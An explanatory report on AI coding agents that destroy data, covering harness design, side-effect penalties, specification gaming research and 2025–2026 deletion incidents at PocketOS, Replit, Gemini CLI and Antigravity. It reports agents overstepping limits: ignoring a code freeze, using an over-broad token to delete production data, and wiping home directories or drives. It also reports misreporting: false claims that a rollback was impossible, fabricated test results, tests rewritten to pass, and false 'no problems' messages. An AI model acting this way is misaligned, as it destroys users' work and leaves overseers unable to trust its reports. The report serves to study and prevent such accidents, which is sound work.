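# Destructive and low-value actions by AI agents with write access to software systems

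## What agents with write access can change, and what can be undone

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next action. Many agents now have write access to software systems, which is permission to change or delete files, data, code or running services. In April 2026 one such agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

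Nobody had attacked PocketOS or asked the agent to delete anything. This kind of harm, which agents do during ordinary and well-meant use, follows a few patterns. The most obvious is destruction, where the agent deletes, overwrites or disables something the user wanted to keep. Another is guessing what an ambiguous request means. For example, a user asks the agent to remove "the old branch", several branches fit, and the agent deletes one without asking which. A third is low-value changes, which take other people time to review or maintain and bring little or no benefit, though they destroy nothing. An agent can make such changes very quickly.

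### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. A separate program, the harness, carries out the model's actions and applies any permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other coding agents work in much the same way.

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the user's request, general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, and notes on the surroundings, such as the current folder.
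2. The model replies either with a message to the user or with a tool call, for example a request to list the files in a folder.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it and adds the output to the prompt.
4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies with a message and no further tool call.

One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the changes are already on disk when the agent's closing message appears. Bolin points out that these changes are often the agent's main output. The closing message is weak evidence of what happened, because the model generates it like any other text. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their file access. In one report, the agent said that no problems had occurred right after it had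 erased a file.

Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. When a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a shorter summary. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost in this step. If a user typed "leave the data folder alone" at the start of a session, the model's prompt may no longer contain that instruction two hours later.

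### How far a command or a token reaches

Harnesses usually give the model two routes to the user's files. One is a set of built-in tools for reading, searching and editing, which the harness implements and can therefore check file by file. The other is the shell, a text interface that can start almost any program on the machine. Shell commands run with the user's own privileges, which operating systems attach to the user's account, not to the task. An agent asked to fix one failing test therefore typically has the same access to the user's tax records as to the test. Anthropic writes in its documentation, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Harnesses can limit this access with an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm an action first, or with a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks or services the agent can use.

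A small mistake can therefore cause damage far outside the project. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads a bare tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory. The harm reached outside the project folder in 42% of the cases they analysed for impact (a set that includes some demonstrated attacks as well as accidents). Restricting the agent to the project folder would prevent much of this harm, but it would also block a good deal of normal work, since programs read settings from the user's home directory and package managers install software into shared locations.

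An agent that finds an access token can also change systems on other companies' computers. A token is a string of characters that a program sends in place of a password when it makes a request to an online service through an API, an interface for programs. The service carries out any request the token permits. Developers often keep tokens in files on their own machines, where an agent with a shell can read them. The PocketOS agent reached a live database this way. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Railway says the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete request, which Railway's API carried out as it would have for any script. Railway issues tokens with different levels of access, from a single project to everything in a customer's account, and this one had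 the broadest. PocketOS's founder, quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, said the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Railway concedes that its token page did not make the right choice obvious.

In practice, an agent can change anything that the user's account or any token the agent can access has permission to change, and few users will have listed everything that includes.

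The damage an action can do also depends on which system it reaches. Software companies commonly keep a production system, the live one customers use, and a staging system, a separate copy for testing. The two are deliberately similar, so a command may need only a different name or identifier to reach one instead of the other. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the PocketOS deletion as a staging task that reached production because nothing in the instruction enforced the boundary. Engineers use the term "blast radius" for how much an action affects if it goes wrong, and it is usually far larger in production than in staging.

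An action's blast radius is separate from its reversibility. Switching off a feature for every customer has a large blast radius, but switching it back on may take only a minute. An email to one customer has a small blast radius, but nobody can unsend it.

### When a change can be undone

Whether a deletion is a nuisance or a loss depends on whether a good copy survives somewhere the deletion did not reach.

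Program code is usually kept in Git, the most common version control system. Each commit saves a snapshot of the project to its history. According to the Git handbook chapter *Undoing Things*, people can almost always recover what they have committed, even from deleted branches, but work lost before it is committed is "likely never to be seen again". A standard way for an agent to clean up a failed attempt is to restore files to their last committed state, but this also discards anything the user has written in them since then. The agent can't tell from the command whether it will destroy the user's work, so it has to check for uncommitted changes first. Git normally stores the history in a hidden subfolder of the project, so deleting the whole project folder destroys the history too, unless the user has sent a copy to another machine.

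When a Windows user deletes a local file by clicking, the system moves it to the Recycle Bin. Microsoft's *How to bypass the Recycle Bin when deleting files*, a support page from the Windows 95 era, explains that the command-line command `DEL` skips the bin, and it still does. Microsoft also documents a form of the `rd` command that deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Agents do much of their work on the command line, so their deletions tend to be permanent.

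On Railway, likewise, a customer who deleted a storage volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once, with no undo. In both examples, agents used a route that lacked the protection designers had built into the point-and-click interface. Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API after the PocketOS deletion.

Some harnesses now have their own undo feature. Claude Code copies a file before changing it with its built-in editing tool, and the user can rewind to an earlier point in the session. But according to Anthropic, rewinding does not restore files that shell commands changed, and it usually misses edits by subagents, the helper agents to which the main agent hands off work. It also cannot reverse actions on remote databases, APIs or deployments. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control for permanent history.

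*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's API, in data from late 2025 and early 2026. It used Claude to classify the calls and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. That figure includes actions the user may well have wanted, such as emailing a customer. The share of sessions with at least one irreversible call could be a good deal higher, because a long session can contain hundreds of calls.

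Of the harmful incidents whose outcome Zhong and colleagues could determine, 40% involved full or partial permanent loss. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example by restoring backups, and 31% were easy to reverse, often with one Git command. These numbers probably overstate the severity of everyday mishaps, because people seldom publicly report problems they fixed quickly. They also include leaked passwords and keys, which restoring a backup cannot make secret again.

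### Backups, and the GitLab deletion of 2017

A backup helps only if the action that deletes the original cannot also delete the backup. PocketOS's founder complained that Railway stored a volume's backups inside that volume, and quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and it recovered the database.

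Losses like this predate AI agents. On January 31, 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts other developers' code, deleted most of its production database by hand. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company ran a primary database server and a secondary that continuously copied it, ready to take over. Heavy load had broken the copying, and restarting it required emptying the data directory on the secondary. After several failed attempts, at about 23:30 UTC, the engineer ran the deletion on the primary by mistake. The servers' names differed by a single digit. The engineer stopped the command a second or two after noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

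GitLab had several ways to recover data, but they failed that night. Staff had already wiped the secondary database as part of the repair. The daily backup storage was empty because the backup program was the wrong version for the database and stopped with an error on each run. The program sent emails about the errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the proper authentication. The cloud provider's disk snapshots might have helped, but GitLab had never turned them on for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough.

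Most of the data survived by luck, because an engineer had taken an extra snapshot of production about six hours earlier, only to put fresh data into staging for a test. GitLab restored from that snapshot, and the copying alone took around 18 hours because the staging disks were slow. The company lost about six hours of changes, including roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without the extra snapshot, it would have lost nearly 24 hours of changes. The code repositories were unaffected because GitLab stored them elsewhere.

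In a decision directly relevant to agents, GitLab chose not to rely on blocking dangerous commands, reasoning that a safer version of the delete command `rm` would guard against only one of the many ways to lose data. Instead, it planned to make each server's identity more obvious on screen, take hourly snapshots, test restoration automatically and make one person responsible for the backups, since nobody had been before.

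Ji and colleagues later used the GitLab incident as a model for data-deletion tasks in their tests of coding agents. In both, a legitimate clean-up hits the wrong target and does its damage within seconds. One difference is that the GitLab engineer noticed the mistake. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports where they could establish its reaction. One engineer is not a baseline for human error, but noticing matters because an operator who misses a mistake will not stop the command halfway.

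### Pull requests

In most shared software projects, an outsider, human or agent, cannot change the code directly. They submit a pull request, a proposed code change that the project's maintainers review before accepting or rejecting it. The contributor edits a separate copy of the code, and the request shows the maintainers the difference line by line. They can comment, ask for corrections, merge the change into the project or close the request. This protects well against destructive changes, since a bad proposal changes nothing until someone accepts it. But low-value changes still do harm by taking up the maintainers' time and attention, and closing a worthless request does not restore the time it took to read.

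### Four terms from AI research

Explanations of why agents behave in these ways use some older terms. Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions, giving the results a numerical score (the reward), and making the system more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Specification gaming means satisfying the literal goal or score while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is specification gaming of the reward used to train or grade the system. A side effect is damage to something the stated goal did not mention.

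Zhong and colleagues found agents that rewrote a program's tests to make them pass and left the faulty code unchanged. This is specification gaming, and it would also be reward hacking in a training run that rewarded passing tests. The PocketOS deletion looks more like a side effect. By Railway's account, the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem, and the database was in the way.

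## Before 2025: early records of systems that gamed their goals or damaged their surroundings

Long before language models could run commands, researchers described systems that gamed their goals and systems that damaged things their goals left out. The closest early match to today's accidents is a hypothetical example in *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994). A user tells a software agent to bring disk usage below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape.

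Weld and Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, proposed giving such an agent two kinds of standing rule. A "dont-disturb" rule names a condition that the agent must never break, even on a direct order. A "restore" rule names something the agent may change while working but should put back before it finishes. For example, it should recompress any files it had to uncompress. If a restore rule conflicts with the user's request, the agent follows the request.

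The agent checks these rules while it is still planning. Suppose a rule requires every file either to stay on the disk or to have a copy on tape. If deleting `paper.tex` would break the rule, the planner can look for another way to free space or add a step that copies the file to tape first. The check takes little computation, but it depends on strong assumptions, which Weld and Etzioni state. The agent must know everything relevant about the starting state, nothing else may change the system, and every action must come with a complete list of its effects, which a shell command does not have. Someone also has to think of each rule in advance, and much of the later research tried to remove that requirement.

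### GenProg and other programs that gamed their tests

The closest real precedent comes from GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by imitating natural selection. It makes many randomly altered copies of the faulty code, runs each against tests people wrote, and produces more variants of the copies that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts several cases in which this process went wrong.

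In one experiment, the test compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, stored in text files on the same machine. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was clearly still broken. One candidate had deleted all the text files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when the files were missing. The other candidates also got perfect scores because they were all tested against the same files.

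GenProg also failed to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg passed them with a program that always returned an empty list. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a candidate program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever because sleeping uses no processor time.

GenProg made random edits without taking into account what a file was for. The edits eventually produced a deletion that raised the score, so selection kept it. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, nobody was scoring the agent on whether the database survived. But the GenProg experiment shared a weakness with many modern set-ups, because the candidate programs had write access to the files used to grade them. A read-only copy of the answers would have prevented this exploit. According to Lehman and colleagues,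 the researchers dealt with all three cases by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviour, which they could do only after noticing the problem.

A program could also win by crashing its opponents' software. In a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program, trained by simulated evolution, won many games by playing extremely distant moves. Opposing programs enlarged their stored copies of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

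In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy released a program that played Nintendo games by choosing button presses that raised certain numbers in the console's memory, such as the score. It played Tetris badly, and just before the blocks reached the top, it paused the game indefinitely because every other choice led to a loss.

### How the catalogues came about

Lehman and colleagues collected their anecdotes through mailing lists in their field. They received 90 submissions, published 32 and made the contributors co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand. Researchers had usually treated such results as bugs to fix and had shared them only by word of mouth. The editors call the collection a "greatest hits" and describe their list of misjudged scoring rules as "far from exhaustive".

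In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, merged several lists into one. In her post *Specification gaming examples in AI*, she called specification gaming a "somewhat vague category" and said she meant clear hacks, not merely poor solutions. Other researchers kept sending in cases, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the list had grown to around 60 by 2020. In one case, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

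Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate such a trick from real ingenuity. They compare the flipped block with a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which also surprised experts but helped win the game. The difference is whether the designer wanted the result, and the designer may never have written down what they wanted. This makes it harder to decide whether recent agent accidents belong in the catalogue.

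Both collections are good evidence that many different systems exploit badly chosen goals. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because contributors sent in the striking cases and nobody counted the uneventful runs. Most of the examples also come from games and simulations, where a researcher could restart the experiment without losing anything.

### Side effects as a problem of their own

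*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes reward hacking from negative side effects. In its example of reward hacking, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. In its example of a side effect, a robot carrying a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. The robot gets no reward for breaking the vase, but its objective covers only the box, so it will break the vase if that saves even a little time.

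A designer can subtract points when a robot breaks a vase, but cannot list everything else it might break. Amodei and colleagues saw two reasons to hope for a general remedy. First, side effects are similar across different jobs, since knocking over furniture is bad whether the robot is painting or cleaning. Second, people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to make things worse than better. The second argument applies at least as well to the files on someone's computer.

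One proposal was to penalise the agent for changing its environment, but "change" is hard to define. If the penalty measures the difference from the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including those other people make. The penalty could instead measure the difference from what would have happened if the agent had stayed passive, but stopping suddenly can cause harm, for example when a robot is holding a heavy box.

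Another proposal was to limit the agent's influence over its surroundings. The best-known measure of influence, empowerment, roughly counts how many distinct outcomes an agent can reliably choose between. Amodei and colleagues point out that a button for cutting power to a million homes adds almost nothing to this measure. An agent trained to limit its empowerment might even destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

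Amodei and colleagues treated safe exploration separately, meaning how to keep a reinforcement learning system from doing something disastrous while it is still learning. The designer of a robot helicopter can program an override that makes it climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them. For harder cases, they discussed letting the system practise in simulation, keeping it within a region where even its worst action is recoverable, and asking a human about risky steps. They expected problems with asking a human, because an agent may act too often or too fast for a person to check, and would then have to judge for itself which actions are risky enough to ask about. Sandboxes and approval prompts are modern versions of these ideas, and human checks are still a problem.

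### The box in the corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, introduced a set of small worlds in which an agent moves from square to square on a grid. One of them tests for side effects. A box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, so the agent can still move it back.

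The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. The researchers grade it on a second score, hidden from the agent, which also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the careful route earns 43 points on both scores, while the direct route earns 45 on the visible score and 35 on the hidden one. The agent therefore takes the direct route and pushes the box into a corner to gain two visible points.

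Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect the visible reward and ignored whether they could move the box back. The researchers say this was unsurprising because neither algorithm had a mechanism for avoiding side effects. They acknowledge that grading an agent on a score it cannot see can seem unfair, but respond that real goals are often incomplete in this way and that they want agents to follow the spirit of an instruction.

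The suite also has a safe-exploration test, in which a robot must cross an island without touching the water. At each step the robot receives its distance from the nearest water, so it has the information it needs to stay dry. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning.

### Relative reachability

The next step was to find a penalty that would make an agent take the careful route without anyone telling it about boxes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this general form:

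total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and the baseline is the state of the world used for comparison. An agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

An earlier measure of deviation was whether the agent could still return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because either makes a return impossible. It also fails the box test, because even after a sideways push the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting position.

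Relative reachability looks at every possible state of the world. Each state gets a number for how easily the agent can reach it, from 1 if the agent is already there down to 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss across all states:

penalty = average over all states of max(reachability from the baseline − reachability now, 0)

Pushing the box into the corner incurs a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state where the box is elsewhere. Pushing it sideways rules out far fewer states. Similarly, deleting the only copy of a file would rule out every future state in which the file exists, while moving it to another folder would rule out almost none.

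Krakovna and colleagues spent much of the paper on the choice of baseline, because a bad one produces strange behaviour. They built a small simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. On a shared server, the same baseline could give an agent a reason to stop other users from saving their work.

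Comparing the outcome with a world where the agent had never acted causes a different problem. In another test, the agent took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected its reward for rescuing it, and put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Some damage appears later, so they also projected the results of acting and of doing nothing into the future.

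### Attainable utility preservation, with an example

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of all states with a set of other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve those goals. They reasoned that serious damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, probably including the one the designer intended but failed to write down. The other goals can be random, and five were enough in the box test.

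Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the formula in a simple form. For an action a:

adjusted reward(a) = R(a) − λ × average over the other goals of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

R(a) is the task reward. Qᵢ(a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued only that goal. Qᵢ(nothing) is the same quantity if the agent did nothing now. The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is.

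In an invented example, an agent has to free disk space. It can clear a cache, which holds temporary copies that programs can rebuild, for a task reward of 8. Or it can wipe a folder of the user's files, which frees more space and earns 10. The other goals are building a program, finishing a report, printing photos and reading email. Clearing the cache slows down the build and changes nothing else, so the four changes are 2, 0, 0 and 0, an average of 0.5. Wiping the folder changes them by 20, 18, 10 and 0, an average of 12.

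| Action | Task reward | Average change | Adjusted, λ = 0.1 | Adjusted, λ = 1 | Adjusted, λ = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the cache | 8 | 0.5 | 7.95 | 7.5 | −2 |
| Wipe the folder | 10 | 12 | 8.8 | −2 | −230 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 1, the agent clears the cache. With no penalty, or a weight below about 0.17, it wipes the folder. Above 16, doing nothing scores higher than either option, so the agent stops being useful. The formula also doesn't account for whether the user wanted the folder wiped. If they did, an agent with a weight of 1 would still refuse unless the task reward were above 12.

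The vertical bars in the formula mean that the penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, then hiding from that person improves the agent's prospects on nearly every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But penalizing gains can also discourage useful improvements, as Krakovna and colleagues noted in their reachability paper.

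The first tests used worlds with a few dozen states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game with billions of states in which an agent builds or removes patterns of living cells and can easily wreck other patterns nearby. They wrote that both penalties needed more research before they would work in such large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli worked on this the following year, using just one randomly generated extra goal. In the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an ordinary agent. The other results were mixed. In one task the penalty removed only about a quarter of the side effects, and in another it cut them to 63% but the agent also earned less. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight too far, the agent stopped moving,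 as in the last column of the table.

### Why language-model agents were a poor fit

According to *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), Ruan and colleagues had found by 2024 that language-model agents take risky, irreversible actions with tools. But the existing penalties were hard to apply to these agents.

The biggest obstacle to using these measures is calculating them. Krakovna and colleagues said that exact relative reachability was not practical to compute beyond gridworlds. Attainable utility preservation needs an estimate of how every available action would affect each of the other goals. In SafeLife, the agent spent a million practice steps learning this for one goal, in a game it could restart. A coding agent cannot practice that way on a customer's live database. It can also type any command, and the effect may depend on files it has not read or on a service run by another company.

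There is also usually no task reward to subtract the penalty from. Developers train the model first, and in everyday use it works from a written request without getting points for each command. A developer would have to build the penalty into training or add a separate program that scores proposed actions. (From November 2025, developers tried something narrower in training, which was to reward models for keeping users' edits.)

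"Doing nothing" is also an unreliable baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats would not be penalized when compared with that outcome. An agent halfway through moving a database is in a similar position, because stopping there may leave the application broken.

### Attempts in 2026

Some researchers have gone back to the old tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reran AI Safety Gridworlds as text, telling the models which actions were available but not what the goal was or what counted as safe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also added more realistic versions, including a database migration, in which the agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous. *Seen Is Set in Stone* extends the idea of a side effect to reading.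 In its tasks, looking at something can rule out a change that the agent needs to make later, and the agent cannot undo this within the task.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested penalties directly, in a setting where agents could do each other favours that might harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount. This is a milder form of the trade-off in the disk example. The problem was also easier than the one Turner and colleagues took on, because the researchers had decided in advance what counted as harm. Automatic reports of the errors that an agent's earlier changes had caused seemed to work better, helping agents to keep granting favours but carry them out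 more safely.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the most direct successor to attainable utility preservation. Overman and Bayati point out that the original method requires value estimates for every extra goal, offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. In their version, the agent proposes several actions, and a group of overseers scores each one. An overseer can be a smaller language model or a simple rule, and its score might cover only safety or only whether the action stays within the task. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. This removes the need to learn any values by trial and error.

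The weight then adjusts itself during use:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

The loss measures the harm from the last action on a scale from 0 to 1. The target is the average loss that the user will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5% and η equal to 1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one fully harmful action. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss stays at or below the target as long as enough caution eventually prevents harm. In their tests on code editing and text-based games, the measured rates came close to the targets.

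A guarantee about the long-run average offers little protection against accidental deletions, though. The weight rises only after harm is detected, and it gradually falls when none is. That may be acceptable for small, frequent mistakes, but if an agent's first bad action wipes a database and its backups, the weight changes too late to prevent the loss.

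## July to December 2025: the first widely reported deletions

Two coding agents destroyed their users' data within a few days of each other in July 2025, and more cases followed that autumn. The users had asked for routine work, such as tidying a folder. The losses are fairly clear in each case, but the causes are less certain because much of the published explanation came from the agents after the damage.

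### Replit and the code freeze

Replit runs a website where people build apps by describing them to an agent, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days using Replit to build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

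The agent kept making changes and deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin posted about it on July 18. Fortune reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. At the time, Replit apps used one database for both testing and live customer data, so the agent needed no special access to reach production. SaaStr's team had not realised this.

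The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work, and that it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin recovered the data, by hand according to Fortune and with a rollback according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* noted that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. SaaStr said the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have guessed. Lemkin said he nearly lost the data because of the false answer, and told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

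Lemkin also accused the agent of a cover-up. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists fabricated test results and fake data. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), Lemkin believed the agent had invented reports and user data to hide the deletion, while The Register links the fake data to hiding bugs. There is good evidence that the agent produced false material, but much weaker evidence that it was trying to hide something, since an agent may also invent people to fill a table for testing.

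### Gemini CLI and the folder that did not exist

On July 21 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. He had asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. He shared his account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, on the forum Hacker News as anuraag2601.

According to *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent correctly noted that it could not rename a folder from inside it, and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder, `mkdir`, failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. The moves that followed reportedly overwrote all but one of the files.

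A move command can destroy files because it can also rename them. Suppose an agent runs `mv notes.txt archive`. If a folder called `archive` exists, the file goes into it. If not, the command renames the file to `archive`. The next command, `mv budget.txt archive`, then gives the second file the same name and overwrites the first. After twenty such commands, only the twentieth file remains, under the name `archive`.

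Each of these moves can finish without an error even if the folder doesn't exist. The agent could have checked by listing the folder's contents after trying to create it. On Mac and Linux systems, adding a slash after the folder's name, as in `mv notes.txt archive/`, makes the command stop with an error if there is no such folder.

Gupta could not find the new folder, and the old one was empty, as LatestLY's *Gemini AI Blunder* describes. He asked the agent to put the files back. It tried repeatedly to move them out of the folder that had never existed, then gave up. In its last message, it wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". The missing folder is consistent with the first statement. If the moves had overwritten the files, the second was wrong and could have led Gupta to search for copies that no longer existed.

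### How one character changes what a command deletes

On December 8, 2025, a Reddit user reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac while cleaning up an old project. Docker, a company that sells sandboxes for agents and so has a commercial interest in such stories, gives the command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The `rm` command deletes files, and the letters after it make it delete folders and everything inside them without confirmation prompts. Spaces separate the four targets. The first three are folders in the project, and the fourth, the tilde, stands for the user's home directory. The shell replaces the tilde with the full path before `rm` starts, so `rm` receives four ordinary folder names and deletes all four.

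The user lost their documents, their apps' settings and the Keychain, where a Mac stores passwords. Claude Code's login details were also in the home directory, so it could no longer connect to Anthropic. Docker says nothing was recoverable because the disk had already cleared the freed space.

The command fully explains the loss, but not why the agent added the last target. Docker says it does not know, but suggests that the agent may have taken "clean up" to include the home directory or copied a pattern from its training data. Zhong and colleagues list a similar report in which Cursor, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, also added the home directory to a deletion, so the mistake is not limited to one model or harness.

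According to a report filed on November 28, Claude Code correctly chose to delete a folder that it had named `~` by mistake. But it ran `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks around the `~`, so the command deleted the home directory instead. The examples below show how small the difference can be between a safe command and a disastrous one. The last four are for Windows, where `rmdir /s /q` deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation.

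| Command | What it tries to delete |
| --- | --- |
| `rm -rf plan/` | The folder `plan` |
| `rm -rf plan/ ~/` | The folder `plan` and the home directory |
| `rm -rf ~` | The home directory |
| `rm -rf "~"` | A file or folder named `~` |
| `rmdir /s /q "D:\Photo app\cache"` | That one `cache` folder |
| `rmdir /s /q D:\Photo app\cache` | `D:\Photo`, and `app\cache` inside the current folder |
| `rmdir /s /q D:\ cache` | Everything on drive D, and `cache` inside the current folder |
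| `rmdir /s /q D:\` | Everything on drive D |

### The Antigravity drive wipe

The best-known Windows case involved Antigravity, a coding tool that Google launched on November 18, 2025. The user, a Greek photographer and graphic designer whom The Register calls Tassos M, was building an app to rate photos and sort them into folders. He had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without asking. On November 27, the agent deleted everything on his D drive while trying to clear the project's cache.

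The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. Fudzilla reported that a recovery program could not restore any images or videos. Tassos did have copies of most of the lost files on another drive. Google told The Register that it was investigating.

How the agent arrived at that command is disputed. A popular theory was that the path to the cache contained spaces and the agent had left out the quotation marks. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion, which Frontpage copied, tested this by running the unquoted command on a Z drive. The shell split the path at the spaces, tried to delete a folder called `Z:\ETSY`, reported that it could not find the other pieces, and left the rest of the drive untouched. Missing quotation marks alone therefore do not explain the loss. Other commenters suggested a stray space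 after `D:\`, or an agent that responded to each failed deletion by trying the folder above, but they had no record of the deletion to check these ideas against.

Nested quotation marks can also cause a command to target the top of a drive. To pass a command to a second shell, an agent often wraps the whole command in quotation marks, and a path with spaces needs its own pair inside. Many programming languages let a backslash mark the inner pair as ordinary text, but the Windows command shell does not follow this convention and uses the backslash to separate folders in a path. If the shell splits the text in the wrong place, the target can become a lone backslash, which means the top of the current drive.

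A Cursor user describes such an accident in *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*. The agent moved a project to another drive as the user had asked. It then tried, unasked, to delete the empty folder left behind, but faulty quoting turned the command into `rmdir /s /q C:\`, which deleted about 200 GB. In *Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive C:/*, another user had told the agent to delete the working folders from its session and start again. By the user's account, the agent misread the folder's path and targeted the root of the C drive instead.

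### What an agent's "confession" is worth

The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, and it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". Many news stories quoted these statements, and SaaStr's account also gives panic as the cause.

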